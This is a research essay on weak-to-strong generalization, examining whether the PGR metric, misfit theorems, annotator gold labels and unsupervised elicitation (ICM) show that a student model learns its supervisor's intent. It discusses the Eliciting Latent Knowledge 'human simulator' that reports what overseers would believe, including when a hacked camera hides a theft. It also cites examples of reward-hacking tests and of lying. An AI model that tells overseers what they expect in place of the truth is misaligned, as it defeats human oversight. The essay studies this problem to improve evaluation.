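Concern about this kind of copying predates PGR. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, and the AI predicts what the camera will show. If a thief hacks the camera, the AI must account for the hack to predict the footage correctly, so in some sense it "knows" about the hack. The developers want to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

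Training might produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the vault. The "human simulator" reports what it predicts a person who saw the footage would believe. As the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains, the human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a hacked camera only makes it look safe.

If the people who label the training data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better than the honest reporter, because it makes the same mistake. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters tie, because they give the same answers on everything people can judge. Christiano and colleagues consider the tie the more fundamental problem. They think there are promising ways to deal with mistakes, such as penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, or having an AI point out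 how a human judgement might be mistaken. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

Weak labels in PGR experiments are often wrong 20% to 40% of the time, yet students still beat their supervisors. Christiano and colleagues write that developers would be in a good position if training naturally favoured the honest reporter, because a small number of errors would not overturn this tendency. A defender of the alignment reading could argue that a positive PGR may show a similar tendency towards the truth in today's models.

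But the experiment with the supervisor's answer in the prompt shows that this leaning has little effect once copying is easy. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that copying may become much easier. Their student models were trained on text written mostly by people, which did little to teach them to predict a small language model's mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human text would probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues concede that this difference may inflate today's results, and that weak models and people may also make different types of errors. As one check, they propose having third-graders supervise the strongest models to see if human labels give similar results.

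### The misfit theorems

A group of mathematical results makes the link between PGR and copying precise. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur studied models that predict numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. They call the same measure between the student and the weak labels the misfit, and prove that:

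student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the labels. The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor, but it makes four about the student and its training:

- The student learns by adjusting a function on top of fixed internal features, and the functions it can choose from form a convex set. If it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them.
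- One of those functions is exactly the truth.
- The student finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels.
- It has unlimited data to find it with.

The proof treats each function as a point and squared error as squared distance. The student is the allowed point nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is another allowed point. Because the set of allowed points is convex, it contains the straight line from the student to the truth, so moving along that line can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student, between the lines to the supervisor and to the truth, is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

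Suppose there are two items, A and B, whose true values are both 0. The student can predict any number for A, but its features always make it predict 0 for B. A ceiling model trained on the true values makes no error, so PGR can be calculated from the total squared errors. Here are three supervisors that are equally inaccurate:

| Supervisor's prediction for A | Supervisor's prediction for B | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | PGR |
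|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |

The student copies every error it can represent and drops the rest, so PGR in this example is the share of the supervisor's error that the student could not copy. The three rows resemble the three versions of the SciQ experiment, in which the students could reproduce all, some, or none of the errors.

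Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, with extra error terms. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain roughly matched the misfit. They suggest choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. This method picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.0, when the best student had an error of 3.8.

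### Extending the theorems to classification

Most PGR experiments use classification, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to cross-entropy. Their student is a weighted average of many simple classifiers, trained to minimise its disagreement with the supervisor, measured in the opposite direction from normal training. The guarantee is for cross-entropy, so it does not bound a PGR based on accuracy. They note that a student able to represent its supervisor exactly will copy it and gain nothing. On real datasets, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, partly because the strong models could not represent the gold labels exactly.

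In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed the convexity requirement. They found that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly the average of the teachers that the same training could have produced. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from one teacher to another, but it would keep any that all of them share.

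Other results limit the gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student's classification error can be above or below its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training minimises this disagreement, so it also limits how far the student can improve. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training briefly on biased weak labels does not produce a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the truth as the data grow.

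### Why useful disagreement is not shared intent

The misfit theorems don't seem to support the alignment reading, even though the student ends up closer to the truth than the labels it was given. The student is trained only to match the supervisor's labels as closely as it can, and it improves on them only because its features can't represent all of the supervisor's mistakes. If they could, the same training would reproduce those mistakes.

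The theorem also assumes that the student can represent the true function. Charikar and colleagues showed what happens without this assumption by swapping the models, so that the one with better internal features supervised the one with worse features. The student still disagreed with its supervisor, but the misfit now matched the accuracy the student lost. Disagreement helps only when the student can represent the task better than its supervisor, and the amount of disagreement does not show whether it can.

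A student may fail to learn a label even when the supervisor gave it on purpose. Suppose a manager labels customer complaints as urgent or not, and marks every complaint from a hospital as urgent because she wants hospitals served first. A student that has trouble representing this exception may drop it, just as it would drop an accidental error. This raises the student's PGR if the gold labels record only how severe each complaint was, since her exceptions then count as errors, but lowers it if they record what she wanted.

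## Moral judgments and chat preferences as gold labels

Whether the manager's rule about hospitals counts as an error depends on what the gold labels record. In chess, an engine can check the gold labels, but there is no engine for deciding whether an excuse is reasonable or which of two replies is more helpful. On those tasks the gold label is what some people said, so it matters who they were, what instructions they had, and how the researchers handled disagreements among them.

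### Labels for the moral scenarios

Four of OpenAI's 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a collection that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced to test a language model's "knowledge of basic concepts of morality". In the justice set, a model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently is acceptable. In the deontology set, it judges whether an excuse justifies not doing what was requested, or whether a duty follows from a role such as teacher. In the virtue set, it judges whether a character trait fits the person in a scene. In the utilitarianism set, it judges which of two situations is more pleasant.

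The researchers hired crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the items. They kept a justice or deontology item if four of five workers agreed on its label, a virtue item only if all three agreed, and a utilitarianism item if a majority of seven agreed.

Rules like these still keep some items that divide people, with labels that another group of workers might have reversed. If half of all workers would call an excuse reasonable and half would not, a four-of-five rule could keep the item 37.5% of the time with randomly chosen workers, and a rule requiring three workers to be unanimous could keep it 25% of the time.

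Agreement is high on simple cases. A fifth ETHICS dataset, not in OpenAI's collection, covers everyday moral judgements, and annotators in India agreed with its labels 93.9% of the time. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, also leaves out scenarios on which the judges split. Its figures for each category, which appear to measure agreement between annotators, range from 0.78 for role-based duties to 0.18 for utilitarianism. Low agreement on utilitarianism would not be surprising, since which of two experiences is more pleasant is partly a matter of taste.

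The filtering limits what we can learn from a PGR on these datasets. People would most like to know whether a model follows their intent on contested moral questions, and the researchers removed as many of those as they could with their rules. The filtering may also partly explain why EleutherAI's models were almost perfect on three of the ETHICS datasets.

### Labels for chat replies

OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons are private, but NVIDIA has published several similar datasets, along with its instructions to annotators. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), the contractor Scale AI supplied about 200 US annotators, screened for their English, and one annotator rated each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 US annotators and had at least three rate each response.

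The annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. A 4 for helpfulness meant that the response was "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". In one example from the guidelines, the user wants a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same answer gets a 3. The guidelines also rank a reply that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. Most people would accept that ranking, but another company could reasonably have preferred the full sentence to "No".

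In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt. They chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not rate them as equal.

The researchers then removed disagreement by keeping only the three closest of the three to five judgements for each comparison. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the comparison, which removed 10% of the tasks. They also excluded the 22% of samples whose average was zero.

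The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the comparisons, kappa was 0.489 before filtering, 0.843 after the researchers removed outliers and wide disagreements, and 0.878 after they also removed near-ties. For the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the guidelines and dropped unreliable annotators. About half of all the annotations were excluded.

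The early figures better show how much two people agree about a reply, since keeping the most similar judgements necessarily raises agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the individual judgements to count the pairs on which annotators disagreed about which response was better, ignoring pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such disagreements made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and about 39% of another dataset, MultiPref.

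### People as both supervisor and standard

In the weak-to-strong analogy, the small model stands for people, and the gold labels stand for correct answers that people could not have supplied. But for moral judgments and chat preferences, the gold labels are human judgments, used both to train the ceiling model and to score the test.

A PGR of 1 on these tasks therefore means that the student predicts those people's judgements as well as a model trained directly on them. It doesn't show that the student judges better than they do, because an answer that improves on their label is scored as an error.

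Using people's opinions as gold labels also makes it impossible to catch a human simulator, the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' diamond example that predicts what a person would believe. A student that predicts human opinion loses points on a science quiz wherever people are wrong about the science, but it loses none when their opinions are the labels. If it disagrees with an honest reporter about a moral scenario, the human simulator is marked correct.

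### Random mistakes in the gold labels

The gold labels are sure to contain some mistakes, but not every kind of mistake affects PGR. Suppose that a yes/no test has a share *e* of its labels flipped at random. A model with true accuracy *a* earns a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The same formula applies to the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. PGR uses only differences between their scores, so the *e* at the front cancels. The factor (1 − 2e) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels too, as long as *e* is less than one half. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80%, flipping 10% of the labels changes the measured scores to 58%, 66% and 74%, but PGR stays at 0.5.

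The flips do make PGR less precise. They shrink the measured gap from 20 points to 16, so the same sampling noise moves PGR 1.25 times as far as it would without flips. With 30% of the labels flipped, the gap would be 8 points and the factor would be 2.5.

Preference data may be that noisy. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on several older preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful set, reach only about 70% accuracy on held-out items from the same datasets, which suggests unchecked annotation errors. In Le and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the ceiling on the Helpful set was 71.3%. If random label flips caused the whole shortfall from 100%, *e* would be 0.287, and the measured difference between any two models would be less than half the true difference.

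The cancellation also requires the flips to be equally likely on every item, but people disagree more about hard items than easy ones. Suppose that a test has 50 clear items with perfect labels and 50 contested items on which 30% of the labels are wrong:

| Model | Right on clear items | Right on contested items | True score | Expected measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 35 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
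| Student | 36 | 39 | 75 | 66.6 |
| Ceiling | 45 | 45 | 90 | 78 |

The true PGR is 0.5, but the measured PGR is 0.37 because this student made most of its progress on the items with the worst labels. Dropping the contested items, as ETHICS and HelpSteer tried to do, would lower the measured PGR further, to 0.1, because the student gained only one point out of ten on the clear items. If a student improved mainly on clear items, both measurements would be too high.

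### Mistakes that the annotators share

A bias that annotators share does more damage, because a model can learn it. Suppose a test has 100 items, and on 10 of them a shared bias, such as always preferring the more confident of two replies, makes the gold label wrong by the standard the researchers intended. Measured against the gold labels, the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling scores 90.

| | Score by the gold labels | Biased items on which it follows the annotators | PGR | Right by the intended standard |
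|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 80 | 10 | 0.67 | 70 |
| Student B | 70 | 0 | 0.33 | 80 |

Student A earned ten of its points for wrong answers because it copied the bias, while Student B, which did not copy it, lost ten points for correct answers. A developer who chose between them by PGR would pick the worse judge.

In general, if *b* items are biased and a model follows the annotators on *c* of them, then:

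score by the intended standard = measured score + b − 2c

A model that was right about everything would score 100 by the intended standard and 90 by the gold labels. The ceiling also scores 90 by the gold labels, so both would have a PGR of 1, even though the ceiling is right on only 80 items if it has learned the whole bias, as its training encourages.

This matters more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the measured gap is 30 points, a bias in 2% of the labels can make the true gap differ from it by at most 4 points, so a clearly positive PGR would stay positive. But in the Qwen experiments, the widest gap on any preference dataset was 3.49 points, on HelpSteer3. If the ceiling had learned a bias in 2% of those labels and the supervisor had not, the ceiling would be worse than the supervisor by the intended standard.

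Real preference data contain signs of shared bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues consider this effect small, and it is much smaller than the position bias of AI judges. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may favour the response they read last.

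UltraFeedback, another dataset that Le and colleagues used, is labelled with GPT-4's judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. GPT-4 also scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A student with better judgement than GPT-4 would lose points on UltraFeedback wherever the two disagreed.

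Agreement scores do not reveal such biases, because annotators who all lean the same way agree with one another. Filtering by agreement can even strengthen a bias. If four annotators prefer a confident reply and a fifth notices that it is wrong, the procedure drops the fifth judgement as an outlier. In HelpSteer2, the contractor also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Many of them were probably careless, but a few may have been better judges than the rest.

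### Gold labels in the safety tests

Experiments on tasks closer to safety have often taken their gold labels from software or existing datasets, without asking people to judge each item. An early example is the 2024 pilot study by Ye and colleagues, which found a positive PGR for both recognising unsafe prompts and reducing toxic text.

The 6,421 unsafe prompts came from AdvBench and S-Eval, two collections made for testing language models. These had too few safe prompts, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write some that were "safe and useful". Its prompts included requests to describe the cultural significance of music festivals and to explain the development of the World Bank. A student could do well on this test by learning to recognise essay questions, without learning what makes a request dangerous.

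The "unsafe" labels are also open to dispute. A question about how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos had the gold label "unsafe", but neither the supervisor nor the student flagged it. Many people would call that request distasteful or a nuisance but not unsafe, and by their standard neither model made a mistake.

For toxicity, the standard was Perspective API, an automated scoring tool. Ye and colleagues had the models continue the start of a sentence about corruption in Greece. The student's continuation, which drifted to black knights and "a new york city", scored 0.304, against 0.493 for the supervisor's. The lower score counted as progress even though the student's text was nearly gibberish. The supervisor's text was no more coherent, but the example shows how poorly a toxicity score can measure what a user wants.

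The legal task had the most definite answers. It came from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, and the model had to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a user's question. The student again did better than its supervisor but fell short of the ceiling.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* gives examples from a more recent test of harmlessness, in which GPT-4o compares each model's answer with the dataset's preferred answer. On a question about a lethal poison, only the student trained with RAVEN and the strong model trained on gold labels were rated safer than the preferred answer. Using a judge lets a student do better than the dataset's labels, which would be impossible if it were scored against them. But the result depends on GPT-4o's judgment of harmlessness, so a student may be rated better without being less harmful.

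### When the preference is the intent

One reply is that annotators' preferences are themselves the ground truth, so the annotators can't be wrong about them. If a father asks for a bedtime story, reads two and likes the second better, then the second is the one he wanted, and a student that predicts his choice has learned his intent. Some of the HelpSteer data support this. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so people share preferences that a grading scale misses.

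For matters of taste, I think the reply succeeds. A high PGR there is evidence that the student has learned what those people like.

However, it applies to less of the data than one might expect. In HelpSteer2, paid annotators judged replies to other people's requests, and over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. More importantly, the annotators' scores for helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 with their scores for correctness, but only 0.08 with the length of the answer. So the annotators were mostly judging whether a reply was accurate and complete, and they could be mistaken about that. Similarly, a father might pick the wrong dose of medicine because one reply sounded more confident, but he still wants the right dose.

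For the moral scenarios, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* describes the task as predicting "widespread moral judgments". If that is the goal, the labels are right by definition, and a PGR of 1 is complete success. But that success shows that the student knows what most people think, which a con artist also needs to know. This fits the elicitation reading better than the alignment one, at least if alignment is about motives. The paper itself presents ETHICS as a test of knowledge that might later help people steer chatbots.

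### Better labellers

Another reply is that the problem is real but better labels would reduce it. If the annotators were experts, or had time to reflect, their judgements would be closer to what the researchers intended, and PGR would be a better measure.

HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics replies, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge replies in other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. An engineer can notice a bug that an ordinary annotator would miss, so requiring expertise should remove some of the mistakes annotators share.

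The agreement figures can't confirm that it did. After filtering, kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general prompts, where annotators needed no special qualification. The labels also depend on who manages the annotators. Annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from Translated, which handled languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the replies differed less in quality.

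Expertise is also harder to establish in ethics than in programming. A degree in moral philosophy doesn't settle whether an excuse is reasonable. Labels from ordinary people who had heard the arguments on both sides and had time to think might be more widely acceptable, but they would cost more per item and might still reflect the group's biases.

Better labels would help most if the researchers used them only as the standard and had a different group supervise. Crowd workers could label the student's training data, and the researchers could use specialists' labels to train the ceiling model and score the test. This is close to Burns and colleagues' proposal to have third-graders supervise the strongest models. A student that only predicted crowd workers' answers would have a PGR of about 0, and a PGR of 0.5 would mean that the student had moved halfway from the crowd workers' judgement to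 the specialists'. That would be better evidence than a PGR from ETHICS or HelpSteer, because a student could outperform its human supervisors and score higher for it.

This design works only while the specialists judge better than the student. Once the student overtakes them, their labels have the same defect as the crowd's. Some researchers have instead trained models without any supervisor's labels and compared the results with those from training on crowd labels.

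## Elicitation with no supervisor, and concepts the model finds salient

One way to test how much a student's performance depends on its supervisor is to remove the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels a dataset without any correct answers or weak supervisor's labels, and is then fine-tuned on the labels it produced. On some tasks, the result is about as accurate as the same model trained on gold labels. A high PGR on such a task can't show that a student learned its supervisor's intent, because a student with no supervisor would have scored about as high.

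### How internal coherence maximization works

Every item is a claim, for example that a certain solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and its label is true or false. ICM looks for the set of labels, D, with the highest score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) stands for mutual predictability. The model assigns a probability to each item's label, given all the other items and their labels, and P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. P(D) is high when the labels follow one idea that the model recognises, so that the model can infer any label from the rest.

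I(D) counts contradictions under simple rules. Two different answers to one question can't both be true, and two replies can't each be better than the other. Without such rules, a set in which every label is "true" could score well, because its labels are easy to predict. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, in two opposing pairs. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on a program's tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Four of the 16 possible sets of labels satisfy the consistency rules. Of these, the set that favours honesty and correct code is the most predictable under the model. The opposite set, which favours lying and cheating, is just as consistent and also follows a single idea, but it scores lower because it conflicts with what "harmless"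 means in the model's training text. The wording of the claims therefore specifies the concept, as a supervisor's labels do in other experiments.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It picks a few items, usually eight, and labels them at random.
2. It draws another item, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled items that a consistency rule links to labelled ones.
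3. The model gives the item whichever label it finds more probable in light of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent way of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. ICM keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

Step 4 is necessary because the score penalizes contradictions only lightly. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, so raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 adds 2.2 to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2.

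Occasionally keeping a bad change in step 5 helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept in the first iteration and a 2% chance in the thousandth.

The search took between two and four steps per item. When it began with no labels, the model lacked the context to understand the task and did little better than chance. When it began with random labels on every item, it often got stuck. It still worked when it began with eight labels that were all wrong, and accuracy on one task fell only moderately, because later steps can correct earlier ones.

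### Results against gold labels and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, using Llama 3 base models. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chat replies is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows accuracy on test items.

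| Task | Prompt only | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | Crowd labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | – | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | – | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | – |
| Author's gender | – | 79.7% | 77.0% | – | 80.5% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on all three tasks that had them, and the measured accuracies varied by up to a point between runs. The researchers thought the results looked suspiciously good, so they removed the gold labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model.

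On Alpaca, ICM beat crowd labels by 2.5 points. The training labels came from one annotator per item, while the test labels record the majority opinion of four people. ICM was therefore better at predicting a small group's majority opinion than a model trained on individual votes. That is an advantage, but the test still measures agreement with people's opinions.

Wen and colleagues tested whether these tasks tolerate any moderate amount of label error by randomly flipping gold labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. As examples in a prompt, ICM's labels worked substantially better than the flipped ones. This may be because ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway, so they don't conflict with its understanding of the task. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. In OpenAI's experiments, however, random mistakes did the student little harm.

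Others have questioned which part of the method produces its results. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, although removing the consistency rules on Alpaca almost always led to the same label for every item. On LessWrong, a commenter on a post also titled *unsupervised elicitation of language models* reported from a replication that consistency seemed to matter much more than mutual predictability. Another comment describes follow-up work in which CCS, an older method that relies on consistency alone, did about as well as a version of ICM based on probes. In Wen and colleagues' tests, CCS was far behind, at 63% on TruthfulQA. If simpler methods do work nearly as well on these benchmarks, that is better evidence that the right concept is easy to find there than that ICM is unusually good at finding it.

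### An assistant trained without human labels

Burns and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments, but Wen and colleagues included it. Using a faster version of ICM, they had the base model of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, and used each to train an assistant. The two assistants got about the same average score from a third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier post on Anthropic's blog by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, had reported that training without human labels beat training with them outright for a smaller model, Haiku 3.5.

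This is better evidence than reward-model accuracy alone, because the assistants had to act on what the reward models had learned. However, the judge was also a reward model, so the scores show how highly another model rated the assistants, not whether they would behave well in cases where that model couldn't tell good behavior from bad.

On average, the reward model for Sonnet was less accurate with ICM than with 5,000 human labels. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues note that a method that only elicits is limited to knowledge already in the model.

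### PGR without a supervisor

The PGR formula includes the supervisor's accuracy but doesn't account for whether the student ever saw the supervisor's labels. In the gender task, five people hired by the researchers were right about 60% of the time. Using that figure as the weak supervisor's accuracy gives the ICM model a PGR of (79.7 − 60) ÷ (80.5 − 60), or 0.96, even though its training labels came from the model itself.

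If we measured from the zero-shot baseline, we would still credit supervision with all of the improvement a model makes without it. On TruthfulQA, the model improved from 60% with a zero-shot prompt to 90.9% with no supervision, closing 97% of the gap to the gold-trained model.

A more informative zero point for PGR would be the accuracy of a student trained with no supervisor. Accuracy with gold labels was 1.1 points higher than with ICM, which uses no supervisor, on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 0.8 points higher on the gender task. A perfect supervisor could add only that much, and a weak one would probably add less. PGR on these tasks therefore mostly measures what the model could have done without a supervisor.

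A student with a high PGR may well be doing what its supervisor wants. But if it would have done so without the supervisor, its score is no evidence that it learned to do so from the labels.

### A preference that the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and prefers any poem that contains the word "sun". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one used the word, and Llama 70B had to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

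The model surely had the ability to recognise the word "sun", but it had no basis for connecting that word with quality, since it had learned about good poems from what people in general write about them. ICM could still have found a consistent set of labels, such as one based on rhythm or imagery, but it would have been the wrong set.

Even a careless supervisor would help here. Labels for a few hundred pairs, with a quarter of them wrong, would still give the student a strong hint. A student that then scored well above 50% would have learned the preference from the labels, because it had no other source for it. PGR on the poem task would therefore be much better evidence than PGR on TruthfulQA that the student had learned someone's intent.

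### Salience in OpenAI's experiments

Wen and colleagues say ICM failed because it can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the pretrained model. Burns and colleagues had already studied salience in two ways.

One was prompting. The largest models could nearly match fine-tuning when given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, so the researchers repeated the test with labels from a weak supervisor. The results were worse than with correct labels, and improved with stronger supervisors. Small students did poorly, but the largest did as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better, averaged over seven language tasks. Only fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting the largest students.

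Five yes/no labels carry at most five bits of information, and some of these labels were wrong. The model can hardly have learned to understand science questions or judge sentiment from them. More likely, the labels, together with the questions, indicated which of its abilities the researchers wanted.

The other way was to train linear probes on the model's activations. A gold-label probe on the pretrained model reached 72%, while full fine-tuning on gold labels reached 82%, so a simple classifier could not fully read the correct answer from the last layer. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new gold-label probe on the result. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap.

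Training on flawed labels had thus made the correct answer easier to read from the model's features. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student fine-tuned on weak labels. This suggests that the student's answers did not use all the information in its features, perhaps because it had partly learned to repeat its supervisor's mistakes. By Leike's definition, such a student is not fully aligned on the task. The probe can detect this problem but not fix it, because it needs gold labels.

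These experiments measure salience in different ways, by success with a prompt, with a linear probe, or with labels that predict one another, and the measures can disagree. Llama got 60% on TruthfulQA when prompted, so truthfulness was barely salient by that measure, but it was highly salient by ICM's. Without an agreed definition, any low PGR can be blamed on the concept not being salient, which explains nothing unless salience was measured separately.

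### Knowledge that people have written down

Burns and colleagues use the term "pretraining leakage" for the help their models probably got from familiar pretraining text. A superhuman task would not offer that help, because no person could have written the answers. The knowledge might still be in the model. For example, a model trained to predict the course of illnesses from millions of patient records might come to rely on an early sign that no doctor has described, even though no sentence in its training data connects the sign with the name of the disease. Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to elicit than skills that people demonstrate in the training data.

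The AlexNet experiment shows that an ability doesn't have to be labelled in pretraining to be elicited later, since the DINO networks were pretrained without category labels. But people chose the categories and supplied the labels AlexNet learned from, and people can already tell the categories apart, so the experiment doesn't test whether superhuman abilities can be elicited.

The gender task comes closer, since ICM reached nearly 80% and the annotators 60%. Wen and colleagues call the model strongly superhuman at it, but the annotators' figure comes from 100 test items, so its standard error is about 5 points. The annotators were also experienced readers and native speakers, not specialists in this kind of judgement. On the 48 training examples they were right only 53.8% of the time, so it isn't surprising that their labels were little use in a prompt.

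The answers are within human knowledge. The bloggers reported the gold labels themselves, and researchers have published studies of how men and women write blogs. The pretraining text also contains many posts in which bloggers mention their sex. The model has combined more of this evidence than a human reader could, so its ability is superhuman in scale. But Burns and colleagues worry about a different kind of knowledge, which nobody has written down.

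*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain why that kind might be harder for ICM. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-training as ways to find the behaviour that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. The pretrained model acts as a prior, or starting judgement, about which answers are plausible. This prior is good if the truth resembles what people write, but it would favour a coherent mistake if human text makes the truth unlikely.

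*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that unsupervised methods are most useful where there are no correct labels to check them against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

### What pretraining has to supply

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 study what a strong model must bring from pretraining before weak labels can help it.

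In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a task in which each input is a long list of numbers and the correct output is a function of one weighted sum of them. Learning the task means finding the direction given by those weights, v*. The inputs are random noise with extra variation along some direction v. "Pretraining" is principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without labels. If v is close to v*, pretraining roughly finds the concept before the task is specified.

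The analysis assumes that the task is hard, meaning its function has no linear or quadratic trend for training to follow, and that the number of training examples grows only in proportion to input length. According to a result adapted from earlier work, a model that starts from random weights then learns essentially nothing, even from gold labels. A ceiling model trained this way is worse than the weak supervisor, so PGR would be meaningless.

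A model that starts close enough to v* can learn from weak labels. Yao and colleagues prove that, apart from a term that vanishes for very long inputs, the average squared distance between its weights and v* is at most:

w × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − w) × (7δG ÷ μ + 2φ² ÷ μ²)

- τ is the minimum agreement between the starting weights and v*, where 1 means they are identical.
- w starts at 1 and shrinks with every training step, so the limit moves from the starting distance towards the expression in the last bracket.
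- δ is the step size, and G measures the random noise in training.
- μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the model towards v*.
- φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can bend that pull.

With enough training, the guarantee depends on the supervisor's errors and the noise but hardly on the starting point. It holds only if the variation along v is strong enough to detect, v is close enough to v*, the supervisor's errors are small relative to μ, and the steps are small. For three typical functions, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v*. In simulations, students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

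Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which way along it to point, so Yao and colleagues first use the weak supervisor's labels to choose between the two directions. Training on those labels then refines the direction, but too much of it pulled the simulated students back towards the supervisor's level.

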